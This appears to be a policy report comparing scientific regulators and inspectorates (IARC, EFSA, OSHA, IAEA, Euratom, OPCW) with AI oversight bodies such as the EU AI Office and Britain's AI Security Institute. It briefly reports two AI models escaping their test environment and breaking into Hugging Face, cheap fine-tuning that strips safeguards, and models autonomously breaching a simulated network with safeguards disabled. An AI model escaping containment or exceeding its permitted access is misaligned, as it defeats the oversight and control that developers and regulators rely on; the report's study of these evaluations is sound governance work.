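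This accounts for most of the apparent conflict over aspartame. IARC had limited evidence of a link with liver cancer, which was enough to classify it as "possibly carcinogenic". The FAO/WHO experts saw no good reason to change the acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is 2,800 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult. A can of diet drink contains perhaps 200 to 300 milligrams, so the limit is between 9 and 14 cans a day.

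The WHO released both findings together on 14 July 2023 and explained the difference. But Reuters had reported IARC's finding about two weeks earlier, so many people first heard that aspartame might cause cancer without hearing how much of it was safe.

Glyphosate is a harder case, because EFSA also judged the hazard and reached a different answer from IARC. IARC considered only publicly available studies, while EFSA also had unpublished studies from manufacturers. IARC looked at weedkillers as sold, with other chemicals added, while EFSA's conclusion concerned glyphosate itself. They also disagreed about what tumours in some animal studies meant. Each body may have applied its own rules reasonably, but they disagreed about the science as well as differing in their terms.

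IARC cannot ban anything, but its verdict had large consequences. American cancer patients cited it in lawsuits against Monsanto, the developer of glyphosate. Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, agreed in 2020 to pay about $10 billion to settle most of the claims. An AI safety institute that only published research could do similar damage to a developer, and should expect similar attacks on its work.

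EFSA's problem, by contrast, was that outsiders could not check the company studies it relied on. Nearly 100 scientists signed a letter objecting to its conclusion. In 2019 researchers working for members of the European Parliament found that the German institute that drafted the assessment had copied about half of its text on published health studies from the manufacturers' application. The institute replied that adopting passages it agreed with was normal practice. That year the EU's General Court also ruled that EFSA had been wrong to withhold details of the cancer studies.

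The European Union then changed its food law. Since March 2021, EFSA has published companies' studies soon after the companies apply for approval. Companies must also notify EFSA of studies before starting them, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. In a serious controversy, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission studies to check the evidence. An AI assessor that depended on developers' own evaluations would probably want the same three powers from the start.

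The reform did not make the next decision on glyphosate any easier. EFSA finished its new review in July 2023, about a year later than planned, and the Commission extended the existing approval in the meantime. Even with a published assessment from an independent body, the member states twice failed to reach the necessary majority for or against renewal. That left the decision to the Commission, which renewed the approval for ten years.

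AI evaluators could easily produce conflicts of this kind. One institute might report that a model with its safeguards off can help someone make a biological weapon, while another reports that the version on sale adds very little risk, and both could be right. When EFSA and another EU agency disagree on a scientific question, EU law requires them to resolve the difference or publish a joint explanation of it. This duty did not apply to the dispute over glyphosate because IARC is not an EU agency. An AI treaty could impose a similar duty on every institute whose findings it used.

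### Workplace safety in the United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 put research and rule-making in different government departments. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in the health department, studies dangers at work and recommends standards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in the Department of Labor, sets and enforces the standards.

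Congress expected NIOSH's recommendations to lead fairly directly to rules, but few did. According to the Red Book, NIOSH had sent OSHA formal recommendations on nearly 100 subjects by May 1982. In its first ten years OSHA issued permanent health standards for only 23 substances or processes, 14 of them in one batch. NIOSH had mostly chosen its subjects without OSHA, and the Red Book's committee blamed the mismatch on the difficulty of coordinating two organisations in different places under different departments.

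OSHA also came to rely less on NIOSH. After a court told OSHA to do its own review of all the studies behind a standard, it built up its own staff of health scientists, and the government ended up with two groups doing similar assessments. Any AI regulator whose decisions companies can challenge in court is likely to want its own scientists too, even if a good research institute already exists.

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to issue each one, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Experts and officials mainly blamed the growing number of required procedures, changes in political priorities and the strict standard of proof that courts apply to OSHA. One of those procedures, consulting small businesses, adds about eight months. When OSHA rushed to finish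 a rule on repetitive strain and similar injuries, it assigned nearly 50 people instead of the usual five, which delayed other rules.

The separation of OSHA and NIOSH seems to explain little of the delay that GAO measured. OSHA officials thought that working with NIOSH on risk assessments could save "several months" per standard. If that means six months, it is about 6% of the average time to issue a standard, and a full year would be 13%. Deadlines made a much bigger difference. The nine standards for which Congress or a court set a timetable took 55 months on average, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49. Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some procedures, so the deadlines do not account for the whole difference.

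However, GAO counted from when OSHA publicly began work on a standard, which leaves out any earlier delay after NIOSH made a recommendation. NIOSH sent its recommendations on hexavalent chromium, a cause of lung cancer, in 1975. OSHA began work in 1993 and issued its standard in 2006. GAO counted 12.6 years, but workers had waited about 31. The two agencies also did separate risk assessments for this substance. A shared agenda might have shortened the first 18 years, although a regulator reluctant to act could have ignored its own scientists too.

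The case of crystalline silica, a dust that scars the lungs, shows that there can be many other obstacles. NIOSH recommended a stricter limit in 1974. In 2012, a witness told the Senate HELP Committee that OSHA's proposal was stuck in the White House budget office, and that OSHA had estimated the stricter limit would prevent 60 deaths a year. The auditors could not always find the cause of a delay. Safety+Health's *A delayed process* reported that their team leader said nobody had documented the effect of shifting priorities, and could not explain why a scaffolding standard had taken 19 years.

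The mine safety regulator also gets its research from NIOSH, but from a group that works only on mining. The regulator's inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, so its staff know the industry well. Officials told GAO that both the dedicated research group and this knowledge of the industry helped them set standards. The regulator also has a much narrower job than OSHA and faces an easier test in court, so the research group isn't the only explanation. Still, the case suggests that scientists in another institution can serve a regulator well if helping that regulator is their main task. GAO recommended a formal agreement between OSHA and NIOSH, and both agencies accepted.

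### The closure of the EPA's research office

The EPA kept its main research office separate from its rule-writing offices until 2025. That May its head, Lee Zeldin, announced a plan to move the scientists into offices for subjects such as air and water, and to create an Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development* (2025). The EPA argued that this would put science "at the forefront of rulemakings", New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported.

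Bringing scientists closer to rule-makers can have the advantages the Red Book described. But the EPA was also cutting thousands of staff, as the Associated Press' *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs* (2025) reported in July. The reorganisation formally began in September 2025. In early 2026 the agency told the remaining research staff to expect new posts in March, and said this step would involve no layoffs or site closures (E&E News' *EPA to formally shutter research branch* (2026)).

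The EPA's new science office is part of the Administrator's office. Graham (2026) reports in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* that an EPA official acknowledged in June 2026 that the administration's priorities sway the agency's research. The EPA says that important work continues, including research on microplastics and on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals (Arcand, 2026, *Science Is 'Alive and Well' at This Trump Admin Agency*).

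By late 2026 some of the agency's scientific output had disappeared. The EPA's estimates of cancer risk from air pollution, which communities had used for decades to hold polluters to account, were missing that year (Mulkey, *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, August 2026). In September the agency took down its climate research homepage (EDGI, *EPA's Website on Climate Change Research Goes Dark*, 2026). The future of IRIS, a programme in the old office that assessed the health effects of chemicals for many regulators, was still unclear in February (Harvard EELP, *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*).

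Nobody has shown that the closure caused these losses, and staff cuts or a political decision could have had the same effect under the old structure. Functional separation gave the scientists little protection even while it lasted. The administration began stopping research projects on climate change and environmental justice in January 2025, months before it announced the closure, and it fired an air quality researcher with 18 years at the agency for objecting (SEJ's *An EPA Researcher Details the Agency’s Assault on Science* (2026)).

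Independence from OSHA did not protect NIOSH either, since both answered to the same president. In April 2025 the health department sent dismissal notices to most of NIOSH's staff, though it later withdrew many of them.

An international AI laboratory would answer to many governments, so no single one could close it by reorganising an office. But a government that supplied half of its budget or most of its computing power could have much the same effect by withdrawing them. A treaty could include the laboratory's existence and minimum funding in its terms, which only the member states together could change. The laboratory would still depend on members complying with the treaty. In March 2026, NEHA, an association of environmental health professionals, and its co-signatories told Congress that Congress's own spending law already barred the EPA from closing the research office (NEHA, 2026).

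## International inspectorates with their own laboratories

Three international organisations already combine inspectors with laboratories under a treaty: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They are the closest precedents for an AI institution that does both research and verification. Three cases are too few to show how often such institutions succeed, but they show how a scientific result leads, or fails to lead, to a penalty. All three organisations deal with substances that a chemist can measure, which gives them a large advantage over AI inspectors.

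### The IAEA's unequal powers

The Statute of the IAEA, founded in 1957, requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. The founders expected the agency to collect nuclear material and hand it out for peaceful use, but it became an inspectorate instead. Trevor Findlay explains in his chapter on the IAEA in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) that the original plan was never carried out because countries started their own programmes and the superpowers supplied others directly.

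The IAEA still supports research and writes safety standards, but the standards have much less legal force than its inspections. They apply only to the IAEA's own operations, projects it assists and states that ask for them. Findlay writes that states tend to agree only on standards weak enough for all of them to accept, although visits by expert teams have improved practice over the years. Governments did not accept compulsory safety inspections even after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

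*Safeguards*, which check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, are much stricter. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made them compulsory for states without nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would probably cover the United States and China, and therefore most of the companies worth inspecting.

Safeguards start from a state's own declaration of its nuclear material. Inspectors then do a kind of bookkeeping:

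material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

IAEA inspectors check the figures states report for their nuclear material by counting items, examining seals, watching camera footage and taking samples. Some samples go to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and others to accredited laboratories in member states. The IAEA labels samples with code numbers so the analysts do not know which country a sample came from.

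The IAEA's Statute requires it to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, and Findlay puts the number of inspectors at roughly 200. Much of the research is therefore done elsewhere. More than 20 governments and the European Commission run support programmes that develop instruments, train inspectors and lend experts to the agency. The programmes give the IAEA technology it could not afford to develop, but they also let a few rich countries influence which problems get attention. According to Findlay, the United States alone pays up to a quarter of the regular budget.

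The IAEA's Statute requires its inspectors to examine the agency's own operations as well, to check that it follows its safety rules and guards its nuclear material. A similar clause would suit an AI institution that trained its own models.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights of access, and they found undeclared equipment for enriching uranium.

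The inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but had little power to check whether it was complete. An AI institution that tested only the models companies submitted would have the same weakness, however good its tests were.

In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, which was supposed to take two years. One of the main techniques it tested was environmental sampling, in which an inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and a laboratory checks the cloth for uranium particles too small to see. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so a particle containing 20% has been enriched. Enrichment plants shed such particles, and cleaning rarely removes them all.

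In 1995, the agency's governing board accepted environmental sampling at places inspectors could already visit. Inspectors needed new legal powers to go elsewhere, and the board set these out in the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including its uranium mines and manufacture of enrichment equipment, and must admit inspectors to more places, usually within 24 hours.

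This is probably the best example of an inspectorate using research to fix its own rules. The inspectors knew what they had missed, scientists gave them a way to find it, and trials in willing countries showed that the method worked before anyone required it. But national laboratories had developed much of the technique, so the case supports close links with outside scientists as much as a large in-house laboratory. The new powers also took six years, and each state could refuse them. Most have accepted the protocol, but Findlay lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria among those that have not.

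### Iran and the Security Council

If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the IAEA's director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The board must report any non-compliance it finds to the UN Security Council. By itself, the IAEA can only cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials it helped to supply, and suspend a member's rights. These penalties matter little to a state that no longer wants the agency's help.

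Referrals are rare. VCDNP (2022), a think tank in Vienna, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance in the agency's history, including Iran. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered the country to halt some nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not. The council suspended the sanctions under a nuclear deal in 2015, and they came back into force in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspection can lead to serious penalties when the permanent members of the council agree.

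The more recent case began in 2019, when inspectors started finding uranium traces in environmental samples from places where Iran had declared no nuclear material. Iran never explained the traces to the agency's satisfaction. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance, but the board put off reporting this to the Security Council, according to a UK government (2025) statement to the board. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

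The board voted for the referral only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the Security Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto sanctions. In a joint statement with Iran, they complained that it "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". No member of the board has a veto, so the board could reach a finding over the objections of two great powers, but it could not impose sanctions.

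Meanwhile the inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency uses 25 kg as its benchmark for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for ten if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived. In November 2026 the agency's head told the board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

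Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that inspectors have no technical reason to stay away. The dates do not show that the board's finding caused the 2025 attack, but a government that expects a bad report to help its enemies justify an attack has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. An AI institution could face the same problem if states saw a rival's most advanced data centres as military targets.

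### Euratom puts the functions under one treaty

Euratom is the nearest thing to an integrated international agency. Six European countries founded it in 1957, and the European Commission now holds nearly all its powers. The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) tasks it with promoting research, setting uniform safety standards, ensuring they are applied, and supervising nuclear materials. It also has a mandate to promote nuclear industries, since its overall task is to help them grow quickly.

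The treaty separates these jobs. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, carries out the research programme. The Commission must consult a separate group of scientific experts before it drafts *basic standards* for radiation, which include maximum permissible doses. Member governments then adopt the standards, and every member state must put them into national law. The current limit for the public is one millisievert a year from planned activities such as running a power station. The IAEA can only recommend such limits to most of its members.

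Research has weaker political protection than inspection. Governments must unanimously approve each research programme, which can last at most five years, so a single country can block the next one. The inspectors' duties do not expire. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement could leave inspectors with full legal powers but outdated tests.

Euratom's inspectors depend on very precise chemistry, especially at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used fuel and separate the plutonium. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but they have to measure dissolved plutonium. Suppose a plant separates 10,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are consistently 1% too low. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so the 100 kg error could hide the loss of enough plutonium for 12 bombs. An error of 0.1% would be 10 kg, or enough for about one bomb.

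In the 1990s the two large European plants, Sellafield in England and La Hague in France, were expanding. Inspectors had been sending most of Sellafield's samples to a Commission laboratory in Karlsruhe, Germany, which was slow and expensive and meant moving plutonium across Europe. The Commission decided to build laboratories inside both plants, and these opened around 2000.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Sellafield laboratory cost £5.1 million to build and could deliver results within 48 hours. Its robots could analyse 1,000 samples a year, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service. The plant's operator handled the samples as little as possible, which reduced the opportunity to tamper with them. Britain has since left Euratom.

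The La Hague laboratory still works this way. The Commission's energy department owns it and employs the inspectors, who take the samples. Each week, two or three analysts from the Joint Research Centre travel there to test the samples. Analysts have tested around 15,000 samples in more than two decades, or roughly 15 per working week. Their routine method has an uncertainty below 1%. If the result differs from the operator's declaration, they use a slower method with an uncertainty of about 0.1%.

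The analysts do not decide what happens to the company, so the functions are separate in practice. They also improve their methods, because commercial equipment is seldom suitable for such radioactive work. For AI, the equivalent would be a secure test room inside a developer's data centre, where visiting scientists could examine a model without taking a copy. This would give inspectors quick results and reduce the risk of leaks, though the developer would control the building.

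### A fuel plant under administration

In 1990 the European Commission used powers that no global inspectorate has against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at a plant in Lingen, West Germany. On 8 May, workers left a pallet of containers holding about 147 kg of low-enriched uranium oxide beside some empty ones. Three days later another employee assumed that the loaded containers were also empty and replaced their radioactivity labels with "empty" labels. A lorry took them to Luxembourg, and a cargo plane flew them to Seattle.

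The parent company in the United States found the uranium in a routine radiation check. The Lingen plant had not noticed it was missing. The plant told the Commission on 16 May, and on 1 August the Commission decided on a penalty.

The treaty provides for four penalties, in increasing order of severity: a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside administrators, and the removal of nuclear material. In its *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), the European Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert the uranium, but blamed a series of careless mistakes and found a warning too mild. It put the plant under administration for four months, but only for safeguards matters, on which the administrators could see any document and give any instruction to managers or staff.

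The company appealed in October. An appeal normally suspends a Euratom penalty, so the Commission had to ask the judges for immediate enforcement. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) granted the request on 7 December, two weeks before the four months ended. The judges noted that the company had received more than 350 uranium consignments since 1979 and returned the empty containers without a similar mistake. But the company agreed that it needed better checks and did not oppose the administrators staying on.

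The penalty was quick partly because the company had reported itself and nobody disputed the facts. The case is good evidence that an international body can penalise a company directly, but Euratom's laboratories played no visible part, so it is weak evidence that having scientists in the same institution helps. Such severe penalties are uncommon. When a Portuguese research centre failed to keep reliable accounts of its nuclear material, the European Commission warned it in 2021 and gave it three months to report on improvements.

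Euratom could act in this way because its law is *supranational*, meaning that it applies directly to companies and a common court can order its enforcement. The IAEA can only hold a state responsible and rely on the state to deal with the company. Euratom also owns the enriched uranium and plutonium that civilian companies in its territory use, so removing the material is a more natural penalty there than elsewhere. Even so, the Commission had to agree with the German government on who would run the Lingen plant.

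Euratom's founders were six neighbouring countries that were also building a common market and a common court. States with less trust in each other are unlikely to give an AI institution the right to manage their companies. A smaller group of states might do so, and might control AI chips in a similar way, for example by leasing them only to developers who accept inspection. Euratom's safeguards do not cover military material, and governments would almost certainly demand the same exception for military AI.

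### The OPCW borrows its laboratories

The OPCW began work in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. It supervised the destruction of its members' declared chemical weapons, and it inspects about 240 chemical plants in a normal year. Private companies own most of these plants and use the same chemicals for ordinary products, so the OPCW may be a better model for AI than the IAEA.

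Its inspectors can protect trade secrets when they analyse a sample at a plant by running their software in a mode that shows only the chemicals relevant to the convention. Inspectors at an AI institution could use a similar tool to search a data centre's records for signs of a forbidden training run without seeing the developer's code.

The convention also allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of any place in another member state. The OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 states, can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared retaliation or the embarrassment of an inspection that found nothing.

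The OPCW relies on *designated laboratories*, which belong to member states, to analyze samples from a suspected attack. A laboratory has to pass regular proficiency tests to keep this status. The OPCW sends it samples containing hidden chemicals, which it has 15 days to identify, and it fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there.

The organisation sends each real sample to at least two of these laboratories. Suppose each one raises a false alarm in 2% of cases, and their errors are independent. The chance that both do so is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If each detects a real weapon 90% of the time, both detect it only 81% of the time. Requiring agreement makes an accusation much more reliable but lets more offenders escape. The calculation fails if the laboratories share a blind spot, as two AI institutes using the same test might.

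In May 2023 the OPCW opened a Centre for Chemistry and Technology near The Hague, which cost about €34 million, mostly from voluntary contributions. Its staff prepare the proficiency tests, train inspectors and do research. The OPCW thus uses its own modest laboratory to test the other laboratories, and leaves much of the contested analysis to them. An AI institution could test national institutes in a similar way by planting a hidden behaviour in a model, sending them the model and seeing which of them found the behaviour.

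A Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts, who do not represent their governments, advises the OPCW's head on new developments in chemistry. The quality of its advice depends on the information it gets. Soviet scientists had reportedly developed a group of nerve agents called Novichok agents, but before a review conference in 2013, the board reported that it knew too little to comment on whether they existed. Some governments probably knew more and had not told the board.

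### From Salisbury to a new rule

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok agent, and Britain asked the OPCW to check their finding. An OPCW team collected its own samples and sent them to designated laboratories. On 12 April the OPCW confirmed the British finding. It did not say who had made the poison, because chemical analysis alone could not establish that.

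Using the agent was already illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. But the lists determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely look for, and Novichok agents were not on them.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding them in October 2018, and Russia proposed its own list. The Executive Council backed the three countries' proposal in January 2019, and the conference of all members approved it and a revised Russian proposal in November. The changes, which were the first additions to the lists since the convention came into force, took effect on 7 June 2020. That was 27 months after the attack, although identifying the chemical had taken less than six weeks.

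| Case | Evidence | Consequence | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA and Iran | Uranium traces, from 2019 | Report to the Security Council, September 2026 | About 7 years |
| OPCW and Novichok agents | Samples from Salisbury, spring 2018 | New entries on the lists, June 2020 | About 2 years |
| Euratom and the Lingen plant | Company's own report, May 1990 | Administration, decided in August 1990 | 11 weeks |

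The cases differ too much to compare their speed fairly, since a company admitted one breach while a government contested another for years. In the IAEA and OPCW cases, though, most of the delay came from gaining access, hearing explanations and getting governments to agree, and little came from laboratory work.

Taking 27 months to update a list of dangerous AI capabilities would be far too slow. The convention's general ban partly makes up for slow updates, because a new poison is illegal before anyone lists it. An AI treaty could similarly forbid developers from releasing any model that gives serious help with mass killing, and keep a separate list of the capabilities that inspectors test for.

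Governments have also given the OPCW more power to act on its scientific findings. In June 2018 they voted to let it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The penalty was mild and came years after the attacks.

### Isotopes and capabilities

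Competent laboratories will agree that a uranium sample is enriched to 60%, but no comparable measure of AI capability exists. A model's test score depends on the questions, the tools it may use, how long it may work, and whether it detects that it is being tested.

People can still disagree about what an isotope measurement means. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad, and further analysis largely supported this. The dispute was about where the particles came from, not about what enrichment was.

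Nuclear bookkeeping also works because material can't be in two places at once. A thief who takes 10 kg of plutonium leaves the closing stock 10 kg short, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the books still balance. Changing a model can also be cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. An inspector's approval of a model is therefore weak evidence about a version that somebody modified the next day.

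*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" in this literature point to the speed of AI development, the leading role of private companies and the IAEA's trouble with enforcement. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because researchers can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good reason to study the IAEA, but it doesn't show that an AI institution should copy it.

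### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

A better reply is that inspectors could track the hardware. Chips can't be copied the way models can, so bookkeeping works for them. The number of chips a factory makes should equal the total in registered data centres, in transit or scrapped, and any shortfall needs an explanation. Belfield adds that the chip supply is easier to monitor than nuclear trade. Each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

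The number of chips limits how large a model somebody can train:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of time in useful work × seconds

Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips did useful work 40% of the time for 90 days, they could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips.

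One smuggling ring could therefore have supplied a secret project on the scale of the best models of 2023, but not one several times larger. Inspectors would only need to notice when tens of thousands of chips were missing. The IAEA's 25 kg threshold for uranium is similar, but the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every year, then in three years 5,000 chips will be able to do what 40,000 do now. The institution would have to keep lowering its threshold, and would need researchers to work out how far.

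Inspectors could also check whether chips are in use. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with a training run that its owner has not declared. The test does not reveal what the chip is working on. Physical visits could then confirm that the chips are at their registered locations and that nobody has tampered with them. Gomes favours building such checks into the chips and having an international body similar to the IAEA oversee them.

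However, chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find a hidden store, and older chips without the new features will stay in use for years. The larger problem is that many dangerous uses need few chips. People can run and modify small models on ordinary computers, and running a stolen frontier model takes far less hardware than training it did. Counting chips might reveal an undeclared project to build the next frontier model, but not what a finished model can do or who has a copy.

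An AI inspectorate would therefore have two kinds of evidence. A count of missing chips is nearly as reliable as a count of missing fuel rods, so a treaty could attach a fixed consequence to it, such as halting further chip deliveries until the owner accounts for the missing ones. An evaluation is much more open to dispute, so at least two laboratories that have passed proficiency tests should reach the same result, preferably with different methods, before a state or company is penalized for it.

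## AI bodies now at work

The government bodies that test frontier AI models all date from 2023 or later, and several changed their names, leaders or powers during 2026. Their record is too short to show which arrangement makes AI safer, but it does show who can get access to a model, how quickly, and what happens after a worrying result.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office is the closest thing in AI to an integrated agency with power over companies in many countries. It oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Its staff write guidance, evaluate models and prepare penalties. Like Euratom, it deals directly with companies instead of relying on their governments.

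Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026:

- Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access for this purpose.
- Article 93 lets it order a company to fix a problem or take a model off the market.
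- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models before and after their release.

The Act lets the office evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the model may pose a risk to the EU as a whole. The office can ask for access through an API or for the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A company that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules. Before ordering a measure, the office may open a dialogue with the company and make any resulting promises legally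 binding.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts provides an outside check. If the panel suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, it can send the office a *qualified alert*, which gives the Commission grounds to evaluate the model but doesn't oblige it to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. It can raise an alarm even if the office's managers don't want it to, but it has no right of its own to examine a model. Its alerts will depend on published research, tips, and whatever the Commission obtains for it.

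The office has few staff for its workload. Its evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office can buy some of the missing expertise, and in 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with evaluations. The winning contractors act rather like a technical support organisation, but the specialists who can do this work often also work for developers.

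The AI Office's enforcement so far seems to have consisted of requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the models that pose the greatest risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies. The evaluation unit has roughly one employee for each of these companies. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These steps do not yet show whether the office could test a frontier model well enough to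 defend a penalty in court.

An incident in July showed how little a regulator may know without such channels. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The Act already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet punish those that failed to do so, which made the incident an imperfect test of the office.

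Later amendments have left the office's powers over general-purpose models in place. The AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. It also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

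National governments are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their point of contact. The central office was ready to use its powers on time, but much of the enforcement of the other rules still depends on national governments. An AI treaty that left enforcement to its members would probably have the same problem, with no equivalent of the Commission to press them to act.

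### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has put far more effort into testing but has given its testers no power over companies. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the science and technology ministry, can't demand access to a model, set limits or fine anyone. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

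AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, best illustrates what voluntary access can yield. Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weak spot for models to find. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI tested whether a model could discover and exploit a route through such a network on its own (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

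| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models built and repaired their own tools and tested hypotheses about the network. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

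Twelve runs are enough to support a strong conclusion here. If a model's true success rate is *s*, the chance of twelve successes in a row is

*s*¹²

which is 5% when *s* is about 0.78. AISI can therefore say with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time under these conditions. Proving that a dangerous ability exists is thus far cheaper than proving that a bad habit is rare, which can take 30,000 clean runs, so this kind of test suits a small institute.

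The test conditions limit what the results show. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI tested only OpenAI's models, but it expects to test other companies' models later.

Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave AISI a version with the safeguards disabled, which allowed a test that an outsider using the public product could not have done. AISI ran the test from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. AISI published its results 18 days after finishing, which is faster than most regulators work.

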